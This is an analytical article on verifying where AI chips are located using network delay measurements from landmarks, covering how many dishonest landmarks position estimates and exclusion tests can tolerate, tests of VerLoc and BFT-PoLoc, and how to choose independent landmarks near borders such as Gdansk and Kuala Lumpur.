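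A dishonest operator could still relay genuine satellite signals by putting the antenna in Osaka and sending everything it picks up to a receiver beside the landmark in Shanghai. The relay delays all the satellites' signals equally, so the delay looks like an error in the receiver's clock, and the receiver calculates the antenna's position. An independent clock accurate to a millisecond would reveal the relay, since the signals need at least 6.8 ms to reach Shanghai by fibre. The operator could also ignore the receiver and type in false coordinates, unless tamper-resistant hardware signs the position. A plain receiver that updates the landmark's record automatically would be enough to correct honest mistakes, and would have corrected the Brunei record without relying on the host to remember to update it.

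## How many bad landmarks can any method survive?

Timing checks and inspections will find some bad landmarks, but an adversary can corrupt a landmark after it has been inspected. The back-end therefore has to reach the right result even with some unidentified bad landmarks. How many it can tolerate depends on whether it estimates the chip's position or only runs an exclusion test. Below, n is the number of landmarks that measure a chip and k is the number of those that are bad.

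### Why 2k + 2 landmarks are too few for a position estimate

*Towards a Theory of Robust Localization Against Malicious Beacon Nodes*, by Zhong, Jadliwala and colleagues, proves that if k landmarks are bad and there are 2k + 2 or fewer in total, no method that uses only distances can guarantee a maximum error for a position in a plane. The paper is about beacons in radio networks, but the proof relies only on geometry. It assumes that a single adversary controls all the bad landmarks and chooses what they report.

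The proof describes two situations that the back-end cannot distinguish. In this example, one of four landmarks is bad. Landmarks A and B are honest and stand 1,600 km apart on a north–south line. Place P is 600 km east of the midpoint, and place Q is 600 km west of it. By Pythagoras, A and B are each 1,000 km from both P and Q, so their reports fit both places equally well.

Suppose the chip is at P. Landmark C is honest and reports its distance to P, while D is bad and reports the distance it would have measured if the chip were at Q. Now suppose the chip is at Q instead. D is honest and reports its distance to Q, while C is bad and reports its distance to P. The back-end receives the same four numbers in both situations, so any method must give the same answer in both. P and Q are 1,200 km apart, so that answer is at least 600 km wrong in one of them.

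The same argument works for any k. The reports from honest landmarks A and B fit both places, those from k other honest landmarks support P, and those from k bad ones support Q. The reports don't show which group of k is honest. The argument also works for any distance between P and Q, as long as they are mirror images across the line through A and B. The error therefore has no upper limit on an infinite plane, and on the Earth it could reach about 20,000 km, half the circumference.

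An honest majority is therefore not enough. If five of twelve landmarks are bad, seven are honest, but two of those seven may be located where their measurements can't distinguish P from Q.

The theorem covers the worst case. For every layout of landmarks, the attack works for some position of the chip, but it doesn't work equally well everywhere. For example, the mirror image of a chip's position may be in the sea, and a back-end that checks for this can reject it. A registry of where each chip should be is of limited help, because a smuggler chooses where to install the chip. If the chip is registered at P and installed in a suitable building near Q, the registry will support the false answer.

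### What one more landmark makes possible

With 2k + 3 landmarks, a guarantee becomes possible. Let ε be the largest error that an honest distance measurement can have. Zhong and colleagues define a class of methods that all do the following:

1. Draw a ring around each landmark, with an inner radius of the measured distance minus ε and an outer radius of the measured distance plus ε.
2. Find a region that lies inside at least k + 3 rings.
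3. Give any point in that region as the estimate.

Such a region always exists, because the chip's true position lies inside every honest landmark's ring and at least k + 3 of the landmarks are honest. A region far from the chip can't qualify. At most k of its rings could come from bad landmarks, so at least three would have to come from honest ones. Two honest rings can also overlap at a mirror image of the true position, but three can't if the landmarks don't stand in a line and ε is small. The back-end can set k to (n − 3)/2, the largest number of bad landmarks the method can tolerate, so it doesn't need the exact number.

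The error e, the distance between the estimate and the chip, then has a limit:

e < 2ε / sin(½ arcsin(γ sin(α/2)))

Here γ is the shortest distance between any two landmarks divided by the longest distance from a landmark to the chip, and α is the smallest angle between any two lines that join pairs of landmarks. The published formula uses the smaller of this sine and the matching cosine, but the cosine is never smaller.

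This limit can be very loose. For five landmarks, which can tolerate one bad one, with ε = 10 km, γ = 0.5 and α = 10°, the formula guarantees only that the estimate is within about 920 km of the chip. Better spacing would help only somewhat, because ten lines join five landmarks and the smallest angle between any two of those lines can't exceed 18°.

Typical errors are much smaller. Zhong and colleagues simulated 43 beacons scattered over a square 500 m across, with measurement errors of up to 50 m. Even with 20 bad beacons, the most that 43 can tolerate, the average error stayed below 25 m. However, these averages cover about 1,000 random layouts, and an adversary would look for a layout that produces larger errors.

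*Secure Distance-based Localization in the Presence of Cheating Beacon Nodes* (Jadliwala, Zhong and colleagues, 2009) extended the guarantee to measurement errors that grow with distance, as internet timing errors tend to. The largest error of any landmark then replaces ε, and the number of landmarks needed stays the same.

### Filtering and voting

Liu and colleagues had already published two practical methods for sensor networks. One discards reports that don't fit the others. It finds the position with the smallest mean square error ς², their measure of how inconsistent the distances are, and accepts that position if ς² is below a threshold. Otherwise it discards one report and tries again.

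Choosing which report to discard is hard. The most reliable way is to try every combination and keep the largest consistent set, but with ten reports, of which only five agree, this takes at least 387 calculations. A quicker version discards whichever report leaves the smallest ς² among the rest. It needs only about 50 calculations, but it can throw out honest reports when several beacons are bad. An improved version draws the rings and discards the report whose ring overlaps the fewest others. It takes about five calculations and did much better in simulations. These shortcuts mattered for sensors with tiny processors, but a back-end with a dozen landmarks could easily try all of the roughly 4,000 combinations.

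The other method uses voting. The computer divides the area into a grid of, say, 100 cells, and each landmark votes for every cell its ring touches. The computer then draws a finer grid around the cells with the most votes and repeats the vote, until the cells stop getting smaller. Zhong and colleagues place this method in their class, so their guarantee covers it when there are enough landmarks. Jadliwala and colleagues found it about as accurate as one of their own methods but almost 100 times slower.

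Liu and colleagues tested the two methods in their simulated 30 m square, with measurement errors of up to 4 m. They tried one bad beacon, three that gave unrelated false positions, and three that agreed on a false place for the sensor. Both methods greatly reduced the error, and voting did slightly better than filtering. Lies of around 10 m did the most harm to voting, and lies of around 20 m did the most harm to the improved filter. Smaller lies move the estimate very little, and larger ones are easy to reject.

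They also ran a field test on a square about 12 m across, with one sensor and seven beacons that measured distance by signal strength. Both methods worked well with one bad beacon, and with three acting separately. The methods did worse when the three colluded, although the error fell again once the lie was large enough.

Seven beacons are too few to guarantee a position when three are bad, because 2k + 3 is nine for k = 3. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the colluding beacons shifted the sensor's apparent position sideways. In the same layout, they could instead have chosen the sensor's mirror image across the line through two honest beacons, about 9 m from its true position. The false position would then have had five votes to the true position's four.

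### Why coordinated lies are harder to filter

Coordinated false reports all support the same place, whereas uncoordinated ones conflict with each other, so each false place gets few votes. In a filter, coordinated reports also pull the best-fitting position towards the false place, which can make the honest reports look inconsistent.

Coordination also defeats filters that detect erratic measurements. Mukhopadhyay, Srirangarajan and Kar (2019), in *RSSI-based Secure Localization in the Presence of Malicious Nodes in Sensor Networks*, tested a filter that removes a beacon if its signal strength varies too much from one message to the next. It worked well against bad beacons that changed their signals at random. But beacons that have agreed on a false location can each send a false signal that varies no more than an honest beacon's, so the filter cannot detect them. A landmark that subtracts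 the same few milliseconds from every true measurement would look just as normal.

Most published methods assume that the type of attack is known in advance, but the back-end can't have that information, according to Tomic, Beko and colleagues (2025) in *Voting Scheme to Strengthen Localization Security in Randomly Deployed Wireless Sensor Networks*. Their own method is meant for both types. It finds the points where pairs of distance circles cross, scores those points by voting and takes a weighted average of the winners, so it never has to discard a landmark outright. They report errors 30% lower than those of the best earlier methods. The method also identified almost all the bad beacons, but only when the errors those beacons introduced were large compared with ordinary measurement error.

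### From radio sensors to AI chips

All these results come from radio sensor networks, where distance measurements are much less noisy than on the internet. An error of 4 m is small in a square 30 m across, but the Osaka landmark's limit for the chip in Tokyo was 933 km when the true distance is about 400 km, so the error was larger than the distance. A calibration curve would reduce this error, but the guarantee for 2k + 3 landmarks requires ε to be much smaller than the distance from the chip to its nearest landmark. Internet measurements will often not meet that condition. The impossibility result still applies, because more noise can't make two identical sets of reports easier to tell apart.

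A more serious difference is that a sensor has no reason to lie about its position. *LOCOMO*, another version of the same work by Zhong, Jadliwala and colleagues, assumes that the device is honest throughout. A smuggler can delay the chip's replies to selected landmarks, so the guarantee doesn't protect a position estimate against a dishonest owner, even if every landmark is sound. VerLoc and BFT-PoLoc are later systems designed for internet delays, and Sheng and colleagues allow for a target that adds delay.

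### The rule for an exclusion test

An exclusion test avoids most of these difficulties, because added delay can't help a smuggler pass. One short time from an honest landmark is enough to clear a chip, so the back-end's only problem is identifying which short times come from honest landmarks.

A verifier can prevent false clearance with a quorum, the number of landmarks that must each rule out the restricted area before the chip passes. If k landmarks are bad, they can supply k falsely short response times, so the quorum must be at least k + 1. At least one of the short times is then honest, and that one alone justifies passing the chip.

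Bad landmarks can also stay silent or report long times, in the hope of causing a false alarm. The honest landmarks then have to reach the quorum without them, so n − k must be at least k + 1. This gives the rule

n ≥ 2k + 1

To tolerate two bad landmarks, a system needs five landmarks and a quorum of three. If both bad landmarks confirm a smuggled chip's false location, the chip is still one confirmation short of the quorum. If both fail to confirm a chip's true location, the other three can still confirm it.

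A designer who worries more about one kind of mistake can choose a different quorum. With five landmarks, the choices are:

| Quorum | Bad landmarks needed to clear a smuggled chip | Silent landmarks needed to fail an honest chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If a failed check only leads to a visit from an inspector, a quorum of four may be sensible. If a failed check shuts down a data centre, four looks risky, because two silent landmarks would be enough to cause a shutdown.

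The exclusion test needs two fewer landmarks than a position estimate because ruling out a location is easier than finding one. Liu and colleagues proved a related result for voting among sensors. If most beacons are honest, the estimate is never wrong by much more than twice the beacons' radio range, because both the estimate and the sensor must be within range of at least one honest beacon. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which puts no limit on range. In Liu and colleagues' simulation the range was 22 m, so the guarantee allowed an error of more than 44 m in a square 30 m across. That guarantee is almost useless for estimating a position, but an exclusion test only requires the chip to be close enough to one honest landmark.

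Every honest landmark in the count must be near enough to the chip, and far enough from the restricted area, to rule that area out. For a chip in Kuala Lumpur, a landmark in Jakarta could count towards the quorum. It is about 1,200 km from the chip and more than 2,700 km from Hainan, which leaves ample margin for indirect cables. A landmark in Bangkok is about as far from the chip but could not count, because the nearest part of China is only about 830 km from Bangkok. An honest reply from Kuala Lumpur could never arrive soon enough to rule China out.

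The rule also gives only a minimum, because honest landmarks sometimes measure long times. Suppose congestion spoils one in ten honest measurements, independently at each landmark. If two of five landmarks are bad and report nothing, all three honest ones have to succeed, which happens about 73% of the time. Adding two honest landmarks while keeping the quorum at three would raise this to about 99%. Repeating the measurements later would also help, and would probably be cheaper.

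### What independence is worth

A quorum protects the system only if no more than k landmarks are bad at once, and how likely that is depends heavily on whether they fail separately. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of five landmarks has a 5% chance of being bad. If the chances are independent, the probability that three or more are bad is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

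or about 0.12%. If all five are in one country, and there is a 5% chance that its government turns them all, the risk is 5%. That is over 40 times as high, and no better than relying on a single landmark.

Spreading the landmarks over several countries helps only if no single government can control a full quorum. The table assumes that each government independently has a 5% chance of taking control of every landmark in its territory, and that nothing else goes wrong.

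| How the five landmarks are divided | Chance that three or more are bad |
|---|---|
| One in each of five countries | 0.12% |
| Two, two and one in three countries | 0.73% |
| Three and two in two countries | 5% |
| All in one country | 5% |

Moving two of the five landmarks abroad does not reduce the risk of false clearance, because the government with the other three can still meet the quorum alone. Moving one more to a third country cuts the risk to about a seventh. The same arithmetic applies to landmarks that share an operator, hosting company or program.

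This is difficult near a border. Gdansk needs landmarks in or around the city, so the Polish government will probably have authority over most of them. The operator can still vary the hosts and the software, which would at least prevent one break-in from compromising all five landmarks.

Adding more landmarks of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. With nine independent landmarks and a quorum of five, the 0.12% risk falls to about 0.003%. But if an attacker also has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in the program that all the landmarks run, the total risk is about 1.1% with five landmarks and still 1.0% with nine.

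## How did systems built to tolerate bad landmarks perform in tests?

Two systems designed for internet delays, VerLoc and BFT-PoLoc, account for cheating by both targets and landmarks. VerLoc, by Kohls and Diaz, checks the locations of relays in an anonymity network. BFT-PoLoc, by Sheng and colleagues, checks the locations of computers that take part in blockchains, ledgers that many strangers maintain together. In both settings, anyone may run a server and claim a location for it, so some landmarks may well be dishonest. Neither team designed its system for AI chips, but their tests resemble a chip-tracking network more closely than the sensor research does.

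### How VerLoc checks a location

VerLoc has no separate landmarks. Each server in the network, called a node, times other nodes and is timed by them, so a bad node is both a bad landmark and a cheating target. A round of checks has six steps.

1. Each node publishes its internet address, its public key and its claimed location. It can't change these until the round is over.
2. The network produces a random number that nobody could have predicted, for example from the next block of the Bitcoin ledger.
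3. A public formula combines that number with each node's key and picks 50 other nodes as its timing partners. Partnership is mutual, so a node also gets every partner whose own draw included it. In a network of 1,000 nodes, each has about 97 partners on average.
4. Both partners in each pair send 200 timed messages, each containing a fresh random number, and publish the shortest round trip they measured.
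5. Anyone can then use the published times to calculate the node's best-fitting position and most likely country.
6. Anyone can also calculate a confidence score, which shows how many of the times are plausible for the claimed locations.

Nodes have to publish their keys before the random number exists. Otherwise an attacker could keep generating keys until the formula picked mostly the attacker's own nodes as partners.

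To find the best-fitting position, VerLoc averages the two partners' times and converts the average to a distance with a calibration curve. It then moves a trial position around the map until this error is as small as possible:

E = √( Σ (wⱼΔⱼ)² / R )

Here R is the number of partners, and Δⱼ is the difference between the trial position's distance from partner j and the distance estimated from the measured delay. The weight wⱼ accounts for the greater noise in short distances. To find the country, VerLoc draws a circle around each partner, with a radius set by the measured delay and the speed of light in fibre. It then lays a grid over the area the circles share and adds up how well the points in each country fit the delays. A claim succeeds only if the claimed country has the highest total and the confidence score is high enough.

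The confidence score is the share of partners for which the times in both directions imply a plausible speed. For example, a node might claim to be 300 km from an honest partner when it is really 1,500 km away. If its replies take 12 ms each way, they travel at a normal 125 km per millisecond over the true distance, but the claimed distance implies only 25. Internet traffic usually travels at 66 km per millisecond or more. The node can't reply any sooner, so the implausible speed lowers its score.

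VerLoc needs no trusted landmarks once it is running, but its calibration curve depends on some. Kohls and Diaz built the curve from 1.8 million measurements between servers in 16 known locations and 6,042 relays of the Tor network. They consider this reliance acceptable because calibration happens only once, before the system starts.

### What happened when VerLoc's nodes lied

Kohls and Diaz simulated 1,000 nodes placed randomly across fifteen European countries, with delays based on their real measurements. An attacker controlled 50 of the nodes and claimed they were in other countries. Between a third and a half of these false claims succeeded when the confidence score was not used. Requiring a score of at least 0.2 blocked all of them, and no honest node fell below that minimum.

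The minimum score of 0.2 was chosen because it separated honest and bad nodes perfectly in this same setting, so the perfect result is unsurprising. Keeping that minimum and adding more bad nodes was a harder test. The table's count of bad nodes that reached the minimum score is calculated from the published totals.

| Bad nodes | False claims accepted | Bad nodes that reached the minimum score | Honest nodes that scored too low | Honest nodes confirmed in the right country |
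|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 950 | 86% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 900 | 84% |
| 150 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 850 | 81% |
| 200 | 0 | 9 | 23 of 800 | 78% |
| 250 | 0 | 24 | 58 of 750 | 74% |
| 300 | 3 | 70 | 105 of 700 | 68% |
| 350 | 3 | 149 | 151 of 650 | 62% |

VerLoc accepted no false claims until 30% of the nodes were bad, when it accepted three. But the confidence score had begun to fail at lower percentages. When 35% were bad, 149 of the 350 bad nodes passed it, and VerLoc rejected nearly all of their claims only because its country calculation didn't support them.

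It took fewer bad nodes to affect the results for honest ones. Kohls and Diaz say VerLoc can handle up to 20% bad nodes. At that level, 23 honest nodes scored too low, and VerLoc placed another 150 in the wrong country despite acceptable scores. With 50 bad nodes, it had already placed 135 honest nodes in the wrong country despite acceptable scores. In a chip-tracking network, each of these errors would be a false alarm.

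The attacker in the simulation could probably have done better. When the claimed location was closer to an honest partner than the true location was, the attacker apparently left both times unchanged. It could have reported a shorter time for its own half of the exchange. The honest partner's time would already have counted against the score, so this lie would add no penalty, and it would bring the average closer to the time expected from the claimed location. A chip-tracking system could prevent this by using the larger of the two times instead of their average.

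The simulated attacker also placed its nodes and chose its false locations at random. A smuggler would have good reason to claim a nearby location instead, which Kohls and Diaz acknowledge is easier, especially just across a border. They leave the study of such strategies to future work.

Bad nodes can also try to make an honest node fail by reporting implausible times for it. An attacker who controls a fifth of that node's partners can lower the node's score by at most 0.2. Each implausible time counts against both partners, so the attacker's own nodes also lose credibility. A landmark that only checks chips would not face this penalty unless the back-end kept a similar record of its reports.

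Kohls and Diaz also ran a simplified version on the Nym anonymity network and analysed 943 European nodes. The median error was 60 km and the average was 178 km. The test contained no known attackers, so it measured accuracy on the real internet but not resistance to false reports. The accuracy figures are also uncertain, because Kohls and Diaz compared the estimates with locations entered by the nodes' operators. In a check of 1,395 European nodes, 9% of these stated locations were in a different country from the one listed in a MaxMind database. About a third of the 943 nodes fell below the minimum score, even though Kohls and Diaz had relaxed the lower speed limit considerably.

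### BFT-PoLoc and poisoned calibration curves

BFT-PoLoc keeps landmarks and targets separate. The target claims a location, and the system calculates how far from there the target could be. A smaller distance makes the claim more convincing.

Each landmark has its own calibration curve, which shows the greatest distance at which another landmark has responded within a given delay. The curve never falls as the delay increases, so one point can affect a long stretch of it. Suppose honest measurements show a maximum of 500 km for a 10 ms round trip and 700 km for 15 ms. A bad landmark then responds in 10 ms but reports a location 900 km away. This is physically possible, so a speed-of-light check wouldn't catch it. The curve rises to 900 km at 10 ms and has to stay at least that high at 15 ms.

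This causes false alarms, because every target now seems as if it could be farther away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that manipulated calibration could make a regulator consistently misjudge where chips are.

As a defence, Sheng and colleagues divide each claimed distance by its delay and remove the measurements with the highest ratios. If the designer expects up to 20% of landmarks to be bad, the filter removes the highest 20%. In the example, the false measurement has a ratio of 90 km per millisecond of round trip, while the honest measurements have ratios of 50 and about 47.

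If the bad landmarks don't exaggerate their distances, the filter removes honest measurements and makes the curve too low. Targets then look closer than they are, which could lead to a false clearance. Sheng and colleagues noticed this problem in a simulation where every landmark was honest. They propose multiplying the distances by a correction factor, such as 1.2, but don't prove that any particular factor is large enough for the real internet.

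The paper's most prominent result is that accuracy stays above 95% under this attack as long as most landmarks are honest. Accuracy here means how closely the system recovered the slope of the line relating delay to distance in a simulated calibration. The simulation assumed that delay increases linearly with distance, apart from random noise. The figure is not the share of targets the system located correctly while some landmarks were dishonest.

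In a separate illustration with 400 simulated landmarks, 20% doubled their claimed distance, and the filtered curve stayed close to the correct one. Doubling makes the false ratios easy to spot. A more careful attacker would stay just inside the range of honest ratios, and these false claims would do less damage but be harder to remove. The system Sheng and colleagues deployed used a different version of the calibration, which relies on trusted landmarks, so their location test didn't include the filter.

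### How BFT-PoLoc limits false times

Once it has the curves, BFT-PoLoc considers every direction from the claimed location. For each landmark, it calculates how far the target could be in that direction without leaving the landmark's circle:

L = √( D² − s² sin²α ) − s cos α

Here D is the radius of the circle, s is the distance from the landmark to the claimed location, and α is the angle between the chosen direction and the direction straight away from the landmark. The limit is tightest directly away from the landmark. If D is 500 km and s is 300 km, the limit is 200 km in that direction, 400 km to either side and 800 km back towards the landmark.

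A bad landmark can report a very short time and make its limits far too small. To allow for up to k bad landmarks, the system discards the k smallest limits in each direction and uses the next one. As with the quorum of k + 1 for an exclusion test, at least one of the k + 1 smallest limits must come from an honest landmark. The system uses the largest of these, so its limit can't be too small. It then reports the largest result over all directions as the uncertainty.

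Sheng and colleagues prove a soundness theorem, under which even a cheating target can't be farther from its claimed location than the uncertainty. The proof requires that the number of bad landmarks is within the limit and that no honest landmark underestimates its distance to the target. A calibration curve can't fully guarantee the second condition, because the curve comes from ordinary internet traffic and a smuggler with a private fast line might return a reply sooner than it allows for.

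The model also assumes that the adversary corrupts landmarks at random locations, though the soundness proof uses only the number of bad landmarks. Only landmarks within 2,000 km of the claimed location take part in a check, so bad landmarks that are close together can form a majority in a check even if they are a small minority of the network.

### BFT-PoLoc's location test

In the location test, Sheng and colleagues checked whether targets were in the United States. They used 450 RIPE Atlas devices in the United States as honest targets and 206 in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba as cheating targets that claimed to be in the United States. The landmarks were either up to 37 rented cloud servers or 450 RIPE Atlas devices. A target passed if its uncertainty was below 1,000 km.

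| Landmarks | Honest targets with an uncertainty below 100 km | Honest targets that passed | Honest targets that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 37 | 25% | 85% | 15% |
| 450 | 45% | 95% | 5% |

None of the cheating targets passed. However, Sheng and colleagues chose the 1,000 km threshold after seeing that every cheating target's uncertainty exceeded it, so some cheating targets might pass in a new test. Raising the threshold to 1,500 km reduced the failure rate among honest targets to 2% with 450 landmarks, but let about a tenth of the cheating targets pass.

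Calibration also affected how many honest targets passed. With 450 landmarks, the fixed speed of 200 km per millisecond would have passed only 67% of them, compared with 95% for the curve.

All these results assume honest landmarks. Sheng and colleagues also tested the system with 2%, 5% and 10% bad landmarks. They conclude that it withstands 2%, with an error rate of 12%. With 450 landmarks, 2% is nine, or fewer if some are too far away to take part.

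But apparently none of the landmarks in this test lied. Sheng and colleagues describe no false times or locations, only the removal of the most extreme 2%, 5% or 10% of the limits, as the system would have to do if it expected that many bad landmarks. The test therefore seems to measure how many honest targets fail because of this precaution, although the paper's conclusion calls the 12% an error rate for cheating targets. The description of the test also refers to removing the highest values, while the method removes the smallest. This is probably a slip, since removing the highest limits from each direction would hardly have changed the results.

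The test left out false short times, but the soundness theorem already covers them. However, the test may understate the false alarm rate. If bad landmarks reported long times or nothing at all, the system would still discard the smallest limits, which would then all come from honest landmarks, and more than 12% of honest targets might fail.

Sheng and colleagues suggest that the system could tolerate perhaps 10% bad landmarks if it ignored a 60-degree sector around the direction with the greatest uncertainty. Ignoring that sector raised the share of honest targets that passed by 2 to 6 percentage points. For chips, ignoring the most uncertain direction would be dangerous, because a smuggled chip may be there. A back-end could safely ignore a sector only if the sector contained no restricted territory.

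### A later test with fewer landmarks

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of either system's tests or a successful attack on either system. The closest successor is *Incentivizing Geographic Diversity for Decentralized Systems* (2026), by Roeschlin, Markakis and colleagues. Its simulations are more relevant to chips in one respect, because they used groups of only 6 to 40 nodes.

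The system compares each measured time with the known normal delay between the two claimed locations. It flags a node if at least a set number of its measurements don't match. The simulations used real delays between 132 hosts in one data set and 152 in another. Up to five nodes colluded, some by claiming false locations and the others by reporting times that supported those claims.

Detection improved as the group grew and worsened as more nodes colluded. Requiring more mismatches before flagging a node protected honest nodes but let more false claims through. If the required number was higher than the number of nodes with false locations, the system flagged no honest nodes. Ordinary network noise had much less effect. Allowing for delays 10% longer than normal lowered the detection rate by less than 5%.

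Helpers reduced detection most when they were near the claimed location, and hardly at all when they were near the true one. If the claim were true, an honest node near the claimed location would get a very quick reply, so the lack of one is some of the best evidence against the claim. Replacing that node with a helper removes this evidence.

Choosing the right measuring nodes can also stop a lone liar completely. If a target on a network route between two nodes claims to be elsewhere on that route, its claimed location is closer to one of them, and it would have to answer that node sooner than it can. Roeschlin and colleagues extend this argument to a whole network by choosing nodes so that every possible location lies on a shortest route between two of them. In the first data set, this took 54 of the 132 hosts, and a lone liar then could not pass for any other host. Replacing more than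 half of the chosen hosts with random ones substantially increased the possible deception.

That proof doesn't cover collusion, which Roeschlin and colleagues leave as an open problem. Their simulated colluders also never tried to make honest nodes look dishonest, so the results are more informative about false clearances than about false alarms.

Roeschlin and colleagues also propose making operators pay a deposit, which they lose if the system catches them lying. If a lone liar can gain a bonus g, honesty pays as long as

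g ≤ (r + d) × p / (1 − p)

where r is the normal reward, d is the deposit and p is the chance of detection. With a 90% chance of detection, the bonus can be up to nine times the reward and deposit combined. The designers of a blockchain can set the bonus themselves. They would have no such control over what a smuggler offers the operator of a landmark, and a shipment of AI chips can be worth many millions of dollars.

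### From hundreds of landmarks to a handful

A network for checking chips might have several dozen landmarks worldwide, but only a few would be close enough to any one chip. The percentages from VerLoc and BFT-PoLoc don't apply to such small numbers. With five landmarks, tolerating one bad landmark means tolerating 20%, ten times the share that Sheng and colleagues report for BFT-PoLoc. VerLoc handled 20%, but its nodes nearly always had at least 80 timing partners, which helped average out the noise. In tests without attackers, VerLoc's accuracy improved markedly as the number of partners rose from 10 to 80.

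A chip network would have one advantage over these systems because its chips wouldn't serve as landmarks. In VerLoc, an attacker gains a landmark with every node they add, whereas a smuggler would have to corrupt each landmark separately.

VerLoc's random selection could make that harder. Suppose 40 landmarks are near enough to check a chip, and the back-end uses five with a quorum of three. If it always uses the same five, an attacker who corrupts three of them can clear the chip every time. If it draws five at random for each check, all three bad landmarks would be drawn only about 0.1% of the time. Even with eight bad landmarks, the attacker would have a majority in only about 4.6% of draws.

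The back-end would also have to limit repeat attempts. If the owner could request a new draw after each failure, the attacker with eight bad landmarks would have about a 61% chance of getting at least one false clearance in 20 attempts. The draw must be unpredictable and outside the owner's control. In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald outline, a chip's exporter or user contacts the nearest landmark on request, so a smuggler would know in advance which one to corrupt.

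Random selection gives little protection where few landmarks are suitable. In Gdansk, where a landmark has to be very close to rule out Kaliningrad, the back-end might have only six to choose from. Drawing five of the six would leave out only one, so an attacker with four bad landmarks would have a majority in every draw.

### Bad landmarks in one country

VerLoc and BFT-PoLoc spread their simulated bad landmarks at random, but the landmarks controlled by a government or a hosting company would usually be close together. Suppose one government controls five of a network's 50 landmarks, or 10%. If a chip in that country has eight landmarks within range, including those five, 63% of the landmarks in its check are bad.

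A smuggler is also likely to claim that a chip is still in the country that imported it. Bad landmarks in that country would be near the claimed location, where helpers did the most damage in the simulations by Roeschlin and colleagues. The back-end should therefore base its quorum on the largest number of landmarks within range that could fail together, rather than on an average for the whole network, which would understate the risk.

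### Chips near a border

Position estimates tend to be worse at the edge of a network. In VerLoc's simulation, 95% of the failed checks for nodes in Spain involved timing partners that were mostly on one side of the node. For nodes in Romania, which is more central, the figure was 20%. In a related result, *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) shows that, apart from some special cases, rewards can make honest reporting the best strategy for everyone only if the target is certain to be inside the area that the observers surround.

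Landmarks in permitted countries often can't surround a chip near a restricted border. This matters less for an exclusion test, because the most useful landmarks are on the permitted side. A chip in Kaliningrad that claimed to be in Gdansk would have to answer every landmark west of Gdansk sooner than it normally could. In the earlier example with a 500 km circle, the chip could be up to 800 km away towards the landmark but only 200 km away in the opposite direction. If the border is on the side away from the landmark, only the 200 km limit matters. BFT-PoLoc would report 800 km, so a version for chips should calculate the limit towards restricted territory separately.

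Accuracy is the more serious obstacle. A threshold of 1,000 km would be useless in Gdansk, which is only about 100 km from Kaliningrad, Russia. That is roughly the median error in VerLoc's simulation without attackers, so a false location claim could be hard to tell from a true one even if every landmark reported accurately. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats how accurate verification can be near restricted countries as an open research question, and suggests that satellite links might help for chips close to their borders.

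## How can landmarks be kept from failing together, and bad ones be found?

A single failure could corrupt a whole quorum, so the back-end needs data on what the landmarks around a chip have in common. The operator also needs to find bad landmarks before too many accumulate.

### Counting groups instead of servers

| What several landmarks share | What one failure could do to all of them |
|---|---|
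| Operator | Staff falsify times, places or keys |
| Hosting company | Administrators delay traffic, open servers or move them |
| Software | One flaw or bad update falsifies times wherever the program runs |
| Network provider | Slow routes cause false alarms |
| Government | Orders or seizures have any of these effects |

A count of servers can greatly overstate how many are independent. *On Borrowed Time* (Beverly and Rye, 2026) studied the NTP Pool, a free service whose volunteer-run servers give computers the time using the Network Time Protocol (NTP). It counted 6,242 active servers in July 2025, each with its own internet address. Many addresses belonged to the same machine, because their replies gave identical, very precise values for when the server had last corrected its clock. Merging those addresses left 4,752 servers. Merging servers registered to the same account left 3,509,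 and merging those on the same network left 1,227, or 19.7% of the original number.

The true number is probably lower still, because Beverly and Rye could see the account behind only 46% of all the servers they found and didn't merge servers that shared a country or a program.

Counting the landmarks that each operator, host, program and government could corrupt is better than merging all connected landmarks into one group. The largest count is the number of bad landmarks that the quorum must tolerate if one of these parties turns hostile. Merging can overstate that number. If landmarks A and B share an operator, and B and C share a hosting company, merging would put all three in one group, although neither company could corrupt all three.

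### A panel for Kuala Lumpur

The back-end can also limit how much each group counts. Suppose five landmarks can check a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and operator A runs three of them. Distances are approximate, and times are one-way.

| Landmark | Operator | Distance to the chip | Distance to the nearest part of China | Fastest possible time by fibre | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur 1 | A | Under 20 km | 1,870 km | Under 0.1 ms | 9.4 ms |
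| Kuala Lumpur 2 | B | Under 20 km | 1,870 km | Under 0.1 ms | 9.4 ms |
| Singapore 1 | A | 300 km | 1,970 km | 1.5 ms | 9.9 ms |
| Singapore 2 | C | 300 km | 1,970 km | 1.5 ms | 9.9 ms |
| Jakarta | A | 1,200 km | 2,700 km | 6 ms | 13.5 ms |

If every landmark had a vote and a chip needed three votes, operator A could clear a smuggled chip alone. If instead each operator and each government could supply only one vote, and a chip needed two, operator A's three landmarks would count once, as would the two in Malaysia. No single operator or government could then clear a smuggled chip. None could make a legitimate chip fail by switching off its landmarks either, because the others could still supply two votes. For example, if Singapore's landmarks stopped responding, operator B's in Kuala Lumpur and operator A's in Jakarta would be enough.

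Votes from landmarks abroad are less precise. A reply to Kuala Lumpur in 0.5 ms puts the chip within 100 km of the landmark there. A 3 ms reply to Singapore narrows its location only to within 600 km, and a 10 ms reply to Jakarta to within 2,000 km. If the Malaysian landmarks were unavailable, the other votes could rule out China but couldn't show whether the chip was in Malaysia or Indonesia.

The Jakarta test also leaves less room for indirect cables. It allows a route only 2.25 times as long as a straight line, while the Singapore test allows one more than six times as long. In the Tokyo example, the distance limit calculated from the delay was about 2.3 times the true distance. At that ratio, an honest chip would narrowly fail the Jakarta test, although fixed equipment delays matter less on long routes.

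Tolerating two hostile governments would take landmarks in five countries, and few countries in the region are suitable. Bangkok and Manila are too close to China. Perth, Australia, could work only if the route were no more than about a third longer than a straight line. For Gdansk, nearly all the suitable landmarks would be in Poland, so the back-end could realistically limit its reliance on any one operator or hosting company, but not on any one country.

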